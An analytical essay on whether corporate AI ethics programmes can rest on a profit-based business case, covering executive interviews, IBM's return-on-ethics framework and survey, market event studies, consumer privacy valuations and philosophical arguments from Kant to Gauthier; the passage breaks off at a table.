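# Whether AI ethics can rest on profit, and how executives might weigh its human value

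## Ethical requirements for AI and the executives who decide on them

AI ethics, as companies practise it, means deciding what an AI system may do to people, then building and running the system accordingly. This costs money when engineers spend weeks testing a model for bias, a failed safety check delays a launch, or the company gives up data it could have collected. Staff who want a company to bear these costs often argue that the spending will pay for itself, because customers will trust the product and regulators will not intervene. This argument, called the business case for AI ethics, appeals to financial value, which is what something adds to a company's profits or market worth, now or later. But an AI system also affects people who will never be the company's customers or owners. The good and harm it does to all these people is its societal impact, and how far an argument from profit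 can protect them is an open question.

An ethical requirement is a demand on an AI system that follows from an ethical principle, much as a legal requirement follows from a statute. For example, the principle of fairness leads to the requirement that a hiring tool must not reject women more often than equally qualified men, which an engineer can test. A widely used list of requirements appears in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). An expert group appointed by the Commission wrote the guidelines after a consultation on a draft drew more than 500 comments. The group drew seven requirements from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out how a system reaches its results. The examples below are hypothetical.

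| Requirement | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can make informed decisions and can intervene | A caseworker can overrule a system that recommends refusing a benefit claim |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, accuracy, reliability, a fallback plan | A hospital triage tool hands the patient to a nurse when its input data fail a check |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data quality, control of access | Only staff with a stated reason can open recordings from a voice assistant |
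| Transparency | Traceable, explainable decisions; people know they are dealing with AI | A bank tells a rejected applicant which factors counted against the loan |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, access for all | An employer compares how often its CV filter rejects equally qualified men and women |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Effects on society, the environment and future generations | A company weighs the electricity a larger model would use before choosing it |
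| Accountability | Audits, responsibility for outcomes, redress | A person whom a wrong decision has harmed can complain and obtain a correction |

The guidelines are not law, and the requirements differ in who would notice if a company ignored them. Data protection law covers privacy, and a robust product is usually better for the buyer. But well-being, as the guidelines describe it, extends to future generations and other living beings, who are not customers.

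### Why the decision sits with executives

A developer can write a bias test, but usually only an executive can decide that the product will wait for the result. An executive here is a middle or senior manager who decides on strategy, products or budgets. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of people who work on AI in companies, with a cut-off of August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give ethical work lower priority than other AI development, mostly through decisions about staffing and time. Managers direct new posts towards products and models, product teams set the timelines for people who check for bias or privacy problems, and leaders push back when a check would cost money or delay a launch.

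Product managers control much of a product's day-to-day development, but they may not be able to fix this themselves. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product roles about generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The product managers saw themselves as closer to guardrails, upholding standards that someone above them had set. Earlier research had portrayed them as gatekeepers who can stop a product. One interviewee explained that promotion depends on shipping, and 37% of survey respondents named a lack of incentives as an obstacle. Respondents tended to take the steps that were easy to take alone: 47% had acted to protect private data, while 14% had done adversarial testing, in which a team attacks its own system to find its faults.

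Respondents who reported committed leadership had between 1.94 and 4.42 times the odds of having adopted a given practice, after adjustment for firm size and industry. Each respondent reported both leadership commitment and adoption in the same questionnaire, so the comparison cannot show that leaders caused the difference, though the interviews also suggest that leadership matters. The consultancy BCG (2026) found that 72% of 640 chief executives call themselves the main decision maker on AI in their organisation, twice the share of a year earlier.

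### IEEE 7000 and value beyond the accounts

Engineers have offered these executives an account of what an ethical requirement is worth. The IEEE, an international professional association of engineers, published the voluntary *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (Standard 7000-2021) in September 2021, and the standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted it the following year. A project team first describes the planned system and where people will use it. The team then consults stakeholders, the people who have an interest in the system or are affected by it, about the values at stake, and ranks those values. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), three ethical theories guide this step: utilitarianism, which considers consequences, virtue ethics, which considers character, and duty ethics. The team writes requirements from the ranked values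 and designs the system around the risks to those values. It keeps these steps traceable so that one can follow a value such as privacy into the finished design.

"Value" in this vocabulary means worth to people. The introduction to the joint edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), describes socially responsible organisations as recognising that their decisions affect "not just their financial bottom line" but society and the environment, and says companies should aim to create "ethical value". On this view, a requirement can be worth meeting because it benefits the person a system scores or films, whether or not that person pays anyone.

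The standard leaves room for commercial goals. The same introduction offers the prospect of a stronger "value proposition" and less risk, and IEEE's launch statement (2021) recommended the standard to organisations that want better relationships with their customers. Projects that conform to it are supposed to balance time and budget against long-term social responsiveness and accountability, and the drafters considered the commitment of top executives important to achieving this balance.

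### Ten interviews in Finland

Agbese, Khan, Mohanani and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing AI Ethics*, asked executives what value they saw in ethical requirements for AI. They used the term "ethical requirement value" for a requirement's significance to stakeholders, and suggested that it may include human rights and other social values as well as financial value.

Two of the four researchers found interviewees through their industry contacts, and the first interviewees introduced them to others. Of the 13 people they reached, ten took part, each from a different Finnish software company. Seven were managers, including two chief executives, and three were consultants. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. One interviewee belonged to the researchers' own group, and that interview had served as the trial run.

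The ten executives had a fragmented understanding of ethical requirements. Some equated them with ordinary business ethics. Others took them to mean the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and one classed AI ethics as one of the "ilities", engineers' slang for qualities such as reliability. The executives valued ethical requirements as technical and legal requirements but saw no financial value in them. In practice, they implemented them as legal requirements, mostly by following the GDPR.

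The interviewees attributed the missing financial value to the market. A consultant said that if customers do not demand strong ethical consideration in a product, they will not pay for it, and then "I am not ready to build it". This is a fair description of how software firms survive, but it makes the customer the only person whose wishes count, and the customer for a surveillance system is the camera's owner, not the people it films. Other interviewees sounded less settled. An executive in consumer electronics noticed that ethics was absent from the finances and the product road map, which governed decisions, and added that "maybe they should be" there. Another compared ethics with green values, saying that until companies put them on the same level as performance, "nothing is going to happen".

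The remaining two findings are recommendations. Agbese and colleagues concluded that companies could raise the value of ethical requirements by marketing them as sustainability initiatives, roughly as green energy firms do, and by treating ethical failures as business risks. Managers could then handle both with the planning and risk tools they already have. The researchers also sketched one such tool.

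The researchers acknowledge that ten people from one country cannot represent executives in general, and recruiting through acquaintances tends to find people who think alike. The researchers don't report how many interviewees saw no financial value, or provide sales figures to test whether those interviewees were right. The same sentences about the GDPR are attributed once to interviewee 6 and once to interviewee 4, so the quotations need some care. The interviews are undated, but the newest work cited is from 2022, so these executives were probably speaking before generative AI had spread through most companies.

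### Surveys and interviews from 2025 and 2026

Some of the Finnish findings are now out of date. Deng and colleagues found that up to 2022 many developers had not seen fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, whereas later studies report broad awareness, specialised jobs and, in some firms, routine bias tests. Executives have also become more inclined to think that AI ethics can be profitable. Nearly 60% of those surveyed by PwC (2025) said that responsible AI raises return on investment and efficiency. Because PwC sells advice on responsible AI and the survey measured opinion, this is weak evidence that the returns exist, but better evidence of what executives now believe or think they should say.

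One interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), speaking in 2023, saw no trade-off between ethics and making money, because nobody will use a model that people cannot trust. The Finnish consultant thinks ethics does not sell and so will not build it. Although the consultant and the later interviewee disagree about what sells, both judge ethics by whether it sells, at least in these remarks.

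Research on people's reasons finds the same order of priorities. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) reports why AI practitioners consult the people with a stake in a system. They cited commercial interests in the product most often. The 28% who chose legal requirements ranked them second in importance, and reasons without a direct commercial link came last. In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) put three dilemmas to 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. Most of the 11 very rarely argued from ethical values such as fairness or dignity, and many appealed to law, company policy or business practice. The exceptions included a product manager who said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong." The study shows that reasoning from law, policy or business practice exists inside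 AI companies, but its sample is far too small to show how common it is.

Most of these participants build or market products and do not set company budgets. There is less evidence about executives themselves. In April 2026, the American research organisation Just Capital (2026) found that 90% of corporate leaders expect AI to be a net positive for society within five years, against 70% of the public. TechRadar's *Corporate leaders and investors enthusiastic about AI* summarised Just Capital's first survey, in which 17% of corporate leaders considered sustainability when deploying AI and 42% did not consider it at all. Executives evidently view AI's societal impact favourably, but it is less clear that these views influence what they approve.

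Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none, as did an estimated 62% of the largest 1,000. The risks companies named most often included discrimination, cyberattacks, fraud and loss of privacy. Almost no company mentioned the concentration of power among those who control advanced AI, which experts had rated among the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues point out that a company may manage a risk without saying so publicly. The figures therefore show what companies will state in public, and are only indirect evidence of what their executives understand.

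### Two claims about profit

Agbese and colleagues drew a broader conclusion from their ten interviews, which contains a normative claim and a diagnostic claim that need separate treatment. The normative claim is that the importance of ethical requirements should align with human values and go beyond financial value, and that executives should assess requirements accordingly. The diagnostic claim is that if profit is the principal value of AI ethics, this "may indicate" that executives are far from understanding its societal impact.

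The diagnosis does not follow from the norm, although the researchers join the two with the word "hence". An executive might know exactly whom a product harms and sell it anyway, which would breach the norm without any failure of understanding. The normative claim needs an argument about what companies owe to people, which interviews cannot supply. Evidence of what executives know would support the diagnostic claim, but the Finnish interviews covered what managers understood by ethical requirements and how they valued them, which is different from what they knew about their products' effects on outsiders. Whether either claim holds depends partly on what it means for profit to be the main justification.

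Both claims are also in tension with the advice just before them, where the researchers recommend that companies turn ethical requirements into products, stimulate demand for them and use them as a competitive advantage. An executive who followed this advice could end up valuing AI ethics chiefly for its profits, and would then fit the diagnosis. The two positions are compatible if profit gets a requirement onto the road map but something else justifies putting it there. Agbese and colleagues do not draw that distinction. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026), a workshop position paper, gives similar advice, calling for interventions that "align ethical commitments with business imperatives" so that ethical AI can spread.

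For the normative claim the researchers cite Ziesche (2021), in *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, and the citation does not support it. Ziesche's subject is value alignment, the effort to ensure that AI systems pursue goals and values in line with those of humans. Ziesche argues that the effort should extend to nonhuman animals, since leaving them out would be speciesism, and discusses how an AI system might discover what animals want and reconcile the interests of predators and prey. The article does not discuss profit, companies or executives. If anything it cuts against the phrase "human values", because Ziesche objects to treating human values as the boundary. This is not the only slip in that discussion. The researchers also attribute the "defeat device" scandal to Volvo, on the strength of a chapter titled *Do You Own a Volkswagen?*

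The normative claim may still be true even though its citation is bad. IEEE 7000 would have been a closer source, and the researchers cite it for a similar point in their introduction. But the standard's introduction only affirms that companies' decisions affect society, and its drafters assume that this should matter to a company. Neither that introduction nor Ziesche explains why a harm that never affects the company's accounts should count in an executive's budget decision, so the claim needs its own arguments.

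## The business case: how AI ethics is given a financial return

An executive who approves a budget usually wants to know what the money will bring in. The standard measure is return on investment (ROI), which is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. A company that spends $1 million and receives $1.5 million has an ROI of 50%. AI ethics is hard to fit into this ratio because its main achievement is often to prevent something bad, such as a lawsuit, and the accounts don't record what was prevented.

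*The Return on Investment in AI Ethics* (Bevilacqua, Berente and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to calculate that return, called the Holistic Return on Ethics framework. It is meant for organisations that struggle to justify spending on AI ethics. Two of the five researchers worked at the University of Notre Dame and three at IBM, which sells AI systems and tools for governing them.

### Three kinds of return

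The framework adds up three kinds of return. Economic return is money a company can trace directly to the investment, such as an avoided fine, a smaller legal bill, or sales to customers whom a biased system used to turn away. Reputational return comes from what shareholders, officials, employees and customers think of the company. Bevilacqua and colleagues expect a good reputation to bring in revenue eventually, for example because staff stay longer or customers stay loyal.

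The last kind is new capabilities, which they treat as real options. A financial option gives its buyer, for a small payment, the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. A company does something similar when it trains a few engineers to test for bias before it knows whether regulators will require such tests. If regulators do require them, the company can expand the team quickly, and if they don't, it has lost little.

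The full formula is:

$$ROI_{t,N,m}=\frac{\sum_{j=t}^{t+N}\alpha_{j-t}\left[R^e_j(I_t)+R^r_j(I_t)+\sum_{k=1}^{m}R^c_{t,k}(\gamma_k I^c_t)\right]-(I_t+I^c_t)}{I_t+I^c_t}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $t$ | The year in which the company invests |
| $N$ | The number of later years over which it counts returns |
| $j$ | The year in which a particular return arrives |
| $I_t$ | The initial investment in AI ethics |
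| $I^c_t$ | The extra money spent on building capabilities |
| $R^e_j$ | The economic return in year $j$ |
| $R^r_j$ | The reputational return in year $j$ |
| $m$, $k$ | The number of capability options, and the label of each one |
| $\gamma_k$ | The share of the capability money that goes to option $k$; the shares add up to 1 |
| $R^c_{t,k}$ | The return from option $k$ |
| $\alpha_{j-t}$ | The discount factor, which shrinks returns that arrive later |

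For each year, the company adds its three returns and multiplies the total by a discount factor, because money next year is worth less than money today. It then adds up the yearly figures, subtracts its total spending and divides the result by that spending. Bevilacqua and colleagues calculate the discount factor by subtracting the firm's cost of capital from 1 and raising the result to the power of the number of years' delay. With a cost of capital of 10%, a dollar that arrives next year counts as 90 cents. The usual textbook method divides by 1.10 instead and gives about 91 cents, so the choice makes little difference over a single year. The capability term has no $j$, so read literally, the formula would count the same saving every year, but in their own example they count it once.

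Bevilacqua and colleagues give the example of a company with revenues of $100 million that is considering a $1 million platform for managing the risks of its AI. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act allowed fines of up to 6% of revenue, so they assume a fine of $6 million. They suppose that enforcement starts in the second year, which makes the avoided fine worth $5.4 million after discounting. The company also values good press coverage that year at $0.5 million, or $0.45 million after discounting. The managers then notice that spending another $0.3 million on the platform could save $0.5 million in software testing, again worth $0.45 million.

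| Returns counted | Spent | Discounted return | Gain | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided fine | $1.0m | $5.40m | $4.40m | 440% |
| Avoided fine and good press | $1.0m | $5.85m | $4.85m | 485% |
| Avoided fine, good press and cheaper testing | $1.3m | $6.30m | $5.00m | 385% |

The ROI falls in the last row although the company ends up with more money. The testing add-on earns $0.15 million on $0.3 million, a return of 50%, which is good by most standards but lowers the average because the rest of the project returns 485%. An executive who ranked versions of the project by ROI would therefore turn down a profitable capability. The example also leaves out the freedom to wait and see, which is what makes an option valuable. The managers already know what the add-on will cost and save, so they are making an ordinary purchase.

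### How likely the fine has to be

Nearly all of the 440% comes from an assumption that Bevilacqua and colleagues do not state, which is that without the platform the company would certainly pay the fine. Suppose instead that the fine has a probability *p*, and that the platform removes the risk completely. The expected saving is then 5.4 million dollars times *p*, and the return on the $1 million investment is:

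$$ROI = \frac{5.4p-1}{1}$$

The return is positive only when *p* is greater than 1/5.4, or about 18.5%. At a probability of 50%, the return is 170%. At 10%, the company loses 46% of its investment.

A real platform would probably reduce the risk without removing it, in which case *p* should stand for the reduction. If the platform cut the chance of a fine from 30% to 15%, that 15-point reduction would fall short of the break-even probability. The $6 million fine in the example is also the maximum. If regulators typically imposed half of that, the break-even probability would double to 37%. But a company that breaks the law may also face lawsuits and the cost of rebuilding its product, and counting those would lower the break-even probability.

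When the fine is uncertain, returns that are harder to measure can decide whether the project makes a profit. With a 10% chance of a fine, adding the good press raises the ROI from −46% to −1%, and then adding the cheaper testing raises it to 11%. The project goes from a clear loss to a modest profit because of a guess about what press coverage is worth and a forecast of savings in another department. An analyst can usually add or remove half a million dollars of estimated reputational value, depending on whether they want the project approved.

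Executives rarely know the probability of a fine, but they may be able to judge whether it is above or below 18.5%, so the break-even calculation is still useful. The probability may be well above 18.5% for a lender whose regulator has just opened an investigation, and below it for a firm that regulators have never heard of, even if that firm's system treats people worse.

Bevilacqua and colleagues call their example oversimplified and acknowledge that the framework "is not backed by data". IBM nevertheless built a tool on it, the *Holistic Return on AI Ethics Framework Calculator* (2024), which comes with ten worked examples. Users enter their costs, their discount factor and their expected returns for each year. The listed inputs do not include probability, so users have to adjust their figures for it before entering them. In a note on the page, IBM also advises users to consider qualitative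 returns and the impact on society at large, which the calculator does not compute.

### What executives say they earned

In October 2025 IBM's research arm, the IBM Institute for Business Value, published *The AI ethics trust engine*, a survey that seemed to supply the missing data. IBM worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to question 915 executives in 18 industries and 19 countries. Four of the report's five authors had also worked on the framework.

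The researchers sorted the organisations into quartiles by the share of their AI spending that went on AI ethics, including training, tools, staff, outside consultants and research. The lowest quartile spent up to 5% of its AI budget on ethics, the next two spent 6–7% and 8–9%, and the highest spent 10% or more. For each quartile, the researchers averaged the percentage change in operating profit that executives attributed to AI.

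For 2023, the highest quartile credited AI with a rise in profit 34% larger than the lowest quartile did, and over two years the gap averaged 30%. These are relative gaps, since the axis on IBM's chart of profit changes stops at 9%. If the lowest quartile had reported a 6% rise, the highest would have reported about 8%. That is a respectable difference, though much smaller than a reader might expect from "34% higher operating profit".

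The executives also named less direct benefits. Sixty-one per cent said that investing in AI ethics had increased trust, and 57% that it had strengthened their reputation. In one of the report's case studies, a senior leader at a financial services firm called reputational risk "a key factor in justifying positive returns". This leader's team had checked all 165 features of a credit-scoring algorithm used in pricing loans. They removed three that had no causal link to a borrower's ability to repay, but the case study gives no financial value for the result.

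However, 62% of the executives reported regular tension between business goals and ethical values, and 60% called a lack of financial resources a key obstacle. This tension is compatible with long-run profit, because a bias test costs money this quarter and may pay off only years later. But it suggests that most of these organisations do not find AI ethics easy to profit from.

The survey cannot show that ethics caused the extra profit. A company whose AI is already making money can afford an ethics team, so the profit may have come first. Well-managed companies may also be better at both ethics and making money. The profit figures are also the executives' own estimates. It is difficult to work out how much of a year's profit came from AI, and managers who approved a large ethics budget have some incentive to believe that the AI it supports is doing well. Stronger evidence would come from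 a company that introduced the same ethical checks in some business units a year before others, chose the order at random, and compared their audited results.

The IBM Institute for Business Value concedes part of this. It says that spending on AI ethics explains "only a relatively modest portion" of the benefit from AI, and that a large portion would be surprising, but it gives no figure. It reports that the effect is statistically significant when isolated, and considers it most likely linked to an organisation's AI maturity, meaning how experienced and well organised the company is with AI in general. Maturity could lead companies both to spend more on ethics and to benefit more from AI, which would produce the correlation even if the ethics spending had no effect.

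IBM also sells AI governance. The report opens with a list of its consulting services and watsonx software, and closes with advice on how to invest. This commercial interest does not make the executives' answers false, but IBM chose the questions and the comparisons, and it has more reason to publish a positive correlation than a disappointing one.

University researchers have found a similar pattern. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Attention and Firm Innovation*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied how much attention firms give to responsible AI. The University of Westminster (2026) summarised the result as showing that firms which consider the ethics of AI become more productive and innovative. This is encouraging, and the researchers have less to sell, but attention is not the same as spending, and higher productivity does not necessarily mean higher profit.

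### Fifty years of research on responsibility and profit

Since the 1970s, management scholars have studied a broader version of this question, which is whether corporate social responsibility (a company's efforts to help its workers, communities and the environment) is correlated with financial success. There are now enough studies for meta-analysis, which combines many results into one estimate.

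Orlitzky, Schmidt and Rynes (2003), in *Corporate Social and Financial Performance*, pooled 52 studies and found an average correlation of 0.18 between corporate responsibility and financial performance, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to 0.36 after they corrected for sampling and measurement errors. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two things have in common, which is about 3% for the raw figure and 13% for the corrected one. Margolis, Elfenbein and Walsh (2009), in *Does It Pay to Be Good... And Does It Matter?*, analyzed 251 studies and found a lower average correlation of 0.13, or under 2% of shared variation. The median was 0.09, and the results were smaller still in the most recent decade.

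Later reviews sound more confident. *ESG and Financial Performance* (Friede, Busch and Bassen, 2015) gathered the results of more than 2,000 studies of ESG, the environmental, social and governance criteria investors use to rate companies. About 90% of the studies found a relationship between ESG and financial performance that was not negative. Bevilacqua and colleagues cite this review as evidence that responsibility can improve financial performance. But "not negative" includes studies that found no relationship, and counting studies does not measure the size of the effect.

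The direction of cause is as uncertain here as in IBM's survey. Orlitzky and colleagues concluded that influence runs both ways, because profitable companies have more money to spend on good works and then benefit from them. That leaves some room for the business case, but an executive can't treat the correlation as the return on the next dollar spent. On the fairest reading of this literature, being responsible does not seem to cost companies much on average. But that average covers charity donations, pollution controls and employee benefits, so it is little help in predicting whether a particular bias test will pay.

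Margolis and colleagues did find that one condition, whether a company's misdeeds had become public, made a marked difference. This fits the part of the business case about avoiding losses, and share prices offer a way to test that part for AI.

### Share prices after AI failures

Comparing share prices before and after bad news can mislead. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a doctoral thesis in business administration, links an 8% fall in Amazon's share price over two days in October 2018 to reports that the company had scrapped a recruitment algorithm for sexism. But the American stock market fell about 5% over the same two days. Financial economists therefore use event studies, in which they estimate how much a share's price would normally have moved given the rest of the market, then subtract that from how much it actually moved. The difference is called the abnormal return.

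Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, applied this method to 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that the failures reduced firm value. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal return of −21% after AI incidents. That figure comes from only five American firms, so one or two very bad cases could account for most of it.

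Investors seem less troubled by fines. In *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023) examined 31 GDPR fines, totalling €1.83 billion, on listed companies between 2020 and 2022. Only three share prices fell by a statistically significant amount in the 11 trading days around each decision, and the size of the fine made no significant difference. The researchers concluded that the market does not react, and that some companies consider the fines worth paying.

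This conclusion goes further than their data support. Shares in Ticketmaster's parent company fell by 20% more than expected, but the fall was not statistically significant because share prices were so volatile in 2020. The 31 estimates average a fall of about 2%, close to the 1–2% that the researchers cite from earlier work on corporate misconduct, though with so few cases that average is uncertain too. The sample is also only loosely about AI, because it includes listed companies that received large fines for serious GDPR violations, whether or not an AI system was involved.

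The most careful of these studies looks at risk before anything has gone wrong. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) assumed that the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 made investors suddenly aware of what AI could do, including the harm. They used ESG ratings from before the release to gauge how well companies manage social risks, and left out technology firms to focus on companies that use AI. In the two weeks after the release, the worst-rated fifth of companies had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the best-rated fifth had about +1%.

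Several details support this explanation. The penalty was larger for companies with more exposure to AI, and it was linked mainly to the social part of the rating, especially privacy and data security. Prices of options that pay out in a crash rose more for the badly rated companies, but analysts revised their profit forecasts similarly for both groups. Investors apparently saw a greater chance of disaster at the badly rated companies but did not expect them to earn less in a normal year. These companies also fell further behind in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and worries about AI safety were in the news.

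For an executive, this is some of the best available evidence that the market rewards responsible management of AI. Investors who see less risk accept a lower return, so the company can raise money more cheaply. But improvement seems to pay mostly for the worst-rated companies, such as those with reckless data practices. The worst fifth did 2.3 percentage points worse than the middle fifth, while differences among the better-rated groups were small and not statistically significant. An average company might therefore gain little from becoming excellent.

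One result in the same study complicates the claim that ethics is profitable. Among companies with high exposure to AI, a portfolio that bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones returned about 55% over 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as compensation for risk, much as an insurer makes money in years without an earthquake. On their account, the business case holds over a long enough period, because some of the badly rated companies will eventually suffer large losses. But an executive whose bonus depended on the share price in those two years would have had little reason to mind a bad rating. And because ESG ratings cover far more than AI, the study cannot show how much a company would gain by setting up an AI ethics programme.

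### What customers would pay

A more optimistic part of the business case is that customers prefer responsible products and pay extra for them. The executives in the Finnish interviews doubted this, but recent consumer research suggests they were too pessimistic, at least about privacy.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Each made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, with the option of taking neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether people at the company could read the user's conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Because Zou varied these features independently, the choices show how much each of the last three affects what users would pay.

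On average, users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training data. For highly sensitive tasks, they would pay $15.24 to avoid human review. Public debate concentrates on training data, so a company that listened only to that debate might spend its privacy budget on the feature its customers value least of the three.

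People spend no money when they choose an imaginary plan, and their actual behaviour looks different. More than 80% of the users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Zou, who works for the company Profound, attributes much of the gap to ignorance, since roughly 60% did not know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Users who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves. If Zou is right, clearer explanations of companies' practices would increase demand for privacy, but companies with poor practices have a reason not to explain them.

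Harvard Business Review's *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025) reports an even larger effect. In research with 3,268 consumers, responsible features, above all privacy and the ability to audit the system, raised product adoption by up to 63%. That figure is the best case, and a typical feature may do much less.

These results support the business case for requirements that protect the buyer. The users in Zou's experiment were offering to pay for their own privacy. When a bank buys a lending model, however, unfair decisions harm the applicants, who have no say in which model the bank buys. Zou's figures don't measure what the bank would pay to treat them fairly.

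## What it means for profit to be the main justification

A bank that buys a lending model has no financial reason to treat applicants fairly unless unfairness costs it money. If only profit can justify fairness, the bank has no other reason to be fair. Fairness must be worth something apart from profit for the bank to have a reason to treat applicants fairly even when doing so loses money.

### Instrumental and final value

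Something has instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else, as a fire alarm is useful for saving lives. It has final value if it is worth having for its own sake, as most people would say lives are. On most views profit is instrumental, since money is worth having for what its owners can do with it. A bias test is instrumental too, because nobody runs one for its own sake.

Calling a bias test a means is therefore no criticism of it, but the end it serves determines when it is worth running. If the end is fair treatment for applicants, the test is worth running whenever it protects them, whereas a test run for money is worth running only when fairness is profitable.

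The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* that people often confuse the distinction between means and ends with the distinction between intrinsic value, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value, which it gets from elsewhere. She discusses goods that are ends because people take an interest in them. Privacy may be one of these. Perhaps it would be worthless if nobody cared about it, but since people do care, it can be worth protecting for its own sake. An executive who confuses the two distinctions might wrongly conclude that privacy is just a means to satisfied customers.

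### The shopkeeper and the hiring model

Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a merchant who charges everyone the same price, even a child. The customers get honest service, but fixed prices also benefit a busy shop, so the honest service does not show that the merchant acted on principle. In Kant's terms, the merchant acted in conformity with duty by doing what it requires, but did not act from duty, because the motive was self-interest.

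Suppose a software firm sells a model that ranks job applicants. Its largest client audits the model for bias against women every spring, so the firm runs its own test each winter to make sure it will pass. Without the audit, it would not test. The justification for the test, the motive for running it and the argument made for funding it can all differ. The justification, meaning what makes the test worth doing, may be that qualified women should not lose jobs because of their sex. The chief executive's motive is to keep the client. The engineer who asked for the money may care about the women, but wrote "protects a $4 million contract" on the request because that was likely to persuade the finance director.

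The philosopher H. A. Prichard (1912) gives a similar case in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* People who pay their bills because they fear the county court have still done what they ought, though not from the right motive. On this view, the software firm does the right thing when it tests, whatever its reasons, and the women whom the test protects have no reason to regret it.

They have reason to care about the motive, because it predicts what the firm will do next. The audit covers only bias against women, so a firm motivated by profit has no reason to check how the model treats older or disabled applicants, and it will stop testing if the client leaves. Similarly, Kant says that a prudent merchant keeps to a fixed price "where there is much commercial traffic". But a shop that serves only a few passing travellers might make more money by overcharging them.

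### Bowles's argument against a purely financial case

The designer Cennydd Bowles, in *The business case caveat*, warns companies about relying on profit alone. Bowles was helping a client win senior managers' support for responsible technology, and had supplied arguments about risk, revenue and costs. The warning came with them. Set out in steps, it runs roughly like this:

1. A company's case for ethics consists entirely of financial arguments.
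2. Whoever makes that case is claiming that moral behaviour has only instrumental value, and is worthwhile only because it earns money.
3. If that is so, an unethical plan that earns more money is the better plan.
4. Sooner or later, someone will propose such a plan.
5. The people who made the financial case will then have no grounds to object.

The second step treats persuasion as justification. A doctor who tells a patient that giving up smoking will save $3,000 a year is not denying that it also prevents cancer. The step therefore fails as logic, but it is more convincing as a description of companies. If revenue is the argument in every document supporting an ethics programme, colleagues will reasonably assume that revenue is the purpose, and a manager who later objects to a profitable plan on other grounds will seem to have changed the subject.

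The conclusion is also slightly too strong. Someone who cares only about money can still object that the forecast is wrong, perhaps because it leaves out a likely fine. But if an honest forecast still favours the plan, that person has no other grounds to object.

A believer in the business case could reject the fourth step by claiming that, once every cost is counted, unethical plans never earn more over the periods that matter to executives. That is hard to believe, because among companies with high exposure to AI, the worst-rated shares in Ceccarelli and Wang's study outperformed the best-rated ones for two years.

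Bowles's argument depends heavily on profit being the "only" justification. If profit is the main justification but harm to applicants also counts, an executive might refuse to drop a bias test for an extra $50,000 but agree for an extra $5 million. That may be the wrong decision, but the executive still had a reason to object, even though the larger sum outweighed it. Bowles's argument doesn't apply to this position. It has even less force when profit is one of several justifications, because a company can then have good reasons to refuse even if refusing is less profitable.

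In practice, a weak ethical reason may protect people little better than none. An executive who let ethics decide only between equally profitable plans would always have a reason to object to the harmful one, but would still choose it if it earned a dollar more. A company that wants to avoid Bowles's problem therefore has to decide whether it has reasons other than profit and how much they count. Bowles accepts that many of a company's arguments will be financial and recommends adding others, such as the organisation's mission or the sense of personal duty that many staff already feel.

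### Can advantage support morality by itself?

Bowles assumes that a horrifying plan calls for a better objection than an unfavorable forecast. Someone who thinks that all reasons come down to self-interest could reply that the plan would never be in anyone's self-interest, properly understood. This is an old idea in philosophy, and its best versions are argued much more carefully than the usual business case.

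In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Thomas Hobbes (1651) argues that self-interest gives people reason to keep their agreements. He is answering a character called the Foole, who admits that breaking an agreement is unjust but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it would benefit them. Hobbes considers agreements that the other side has already kept, or that some power can enforce. He replies that a reckless act does not become reasonable because a lucky accident saves the person who did it. Nobody can survive without allies, and people who show that they think cheating is reasonable will find allies only among those who misjudge them. Since a cheat can't count on other people's mistakes, cheating is unreasonable even if it sometimes succeeds.

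An AI firm that faked the results of a client's audit would be taking the Foole's advice. Hobbes's reply, in which the cheat risks death, works well against such a firm if discovery is likely and would ruin it. It works less well when the harm is hard to detect or when the firm can survive the penalty, which may be only a fine it has already budgeted for.

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier looked for a more general answer. In 1967 Gauthier had argued that considerations of advantage could never justify accepting a real disadvantage. Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, quotes that argument and adds, "I was wrong." The lecture describes a game in which two players each show heads or tails:

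| You show | The other player shows | You get | The other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
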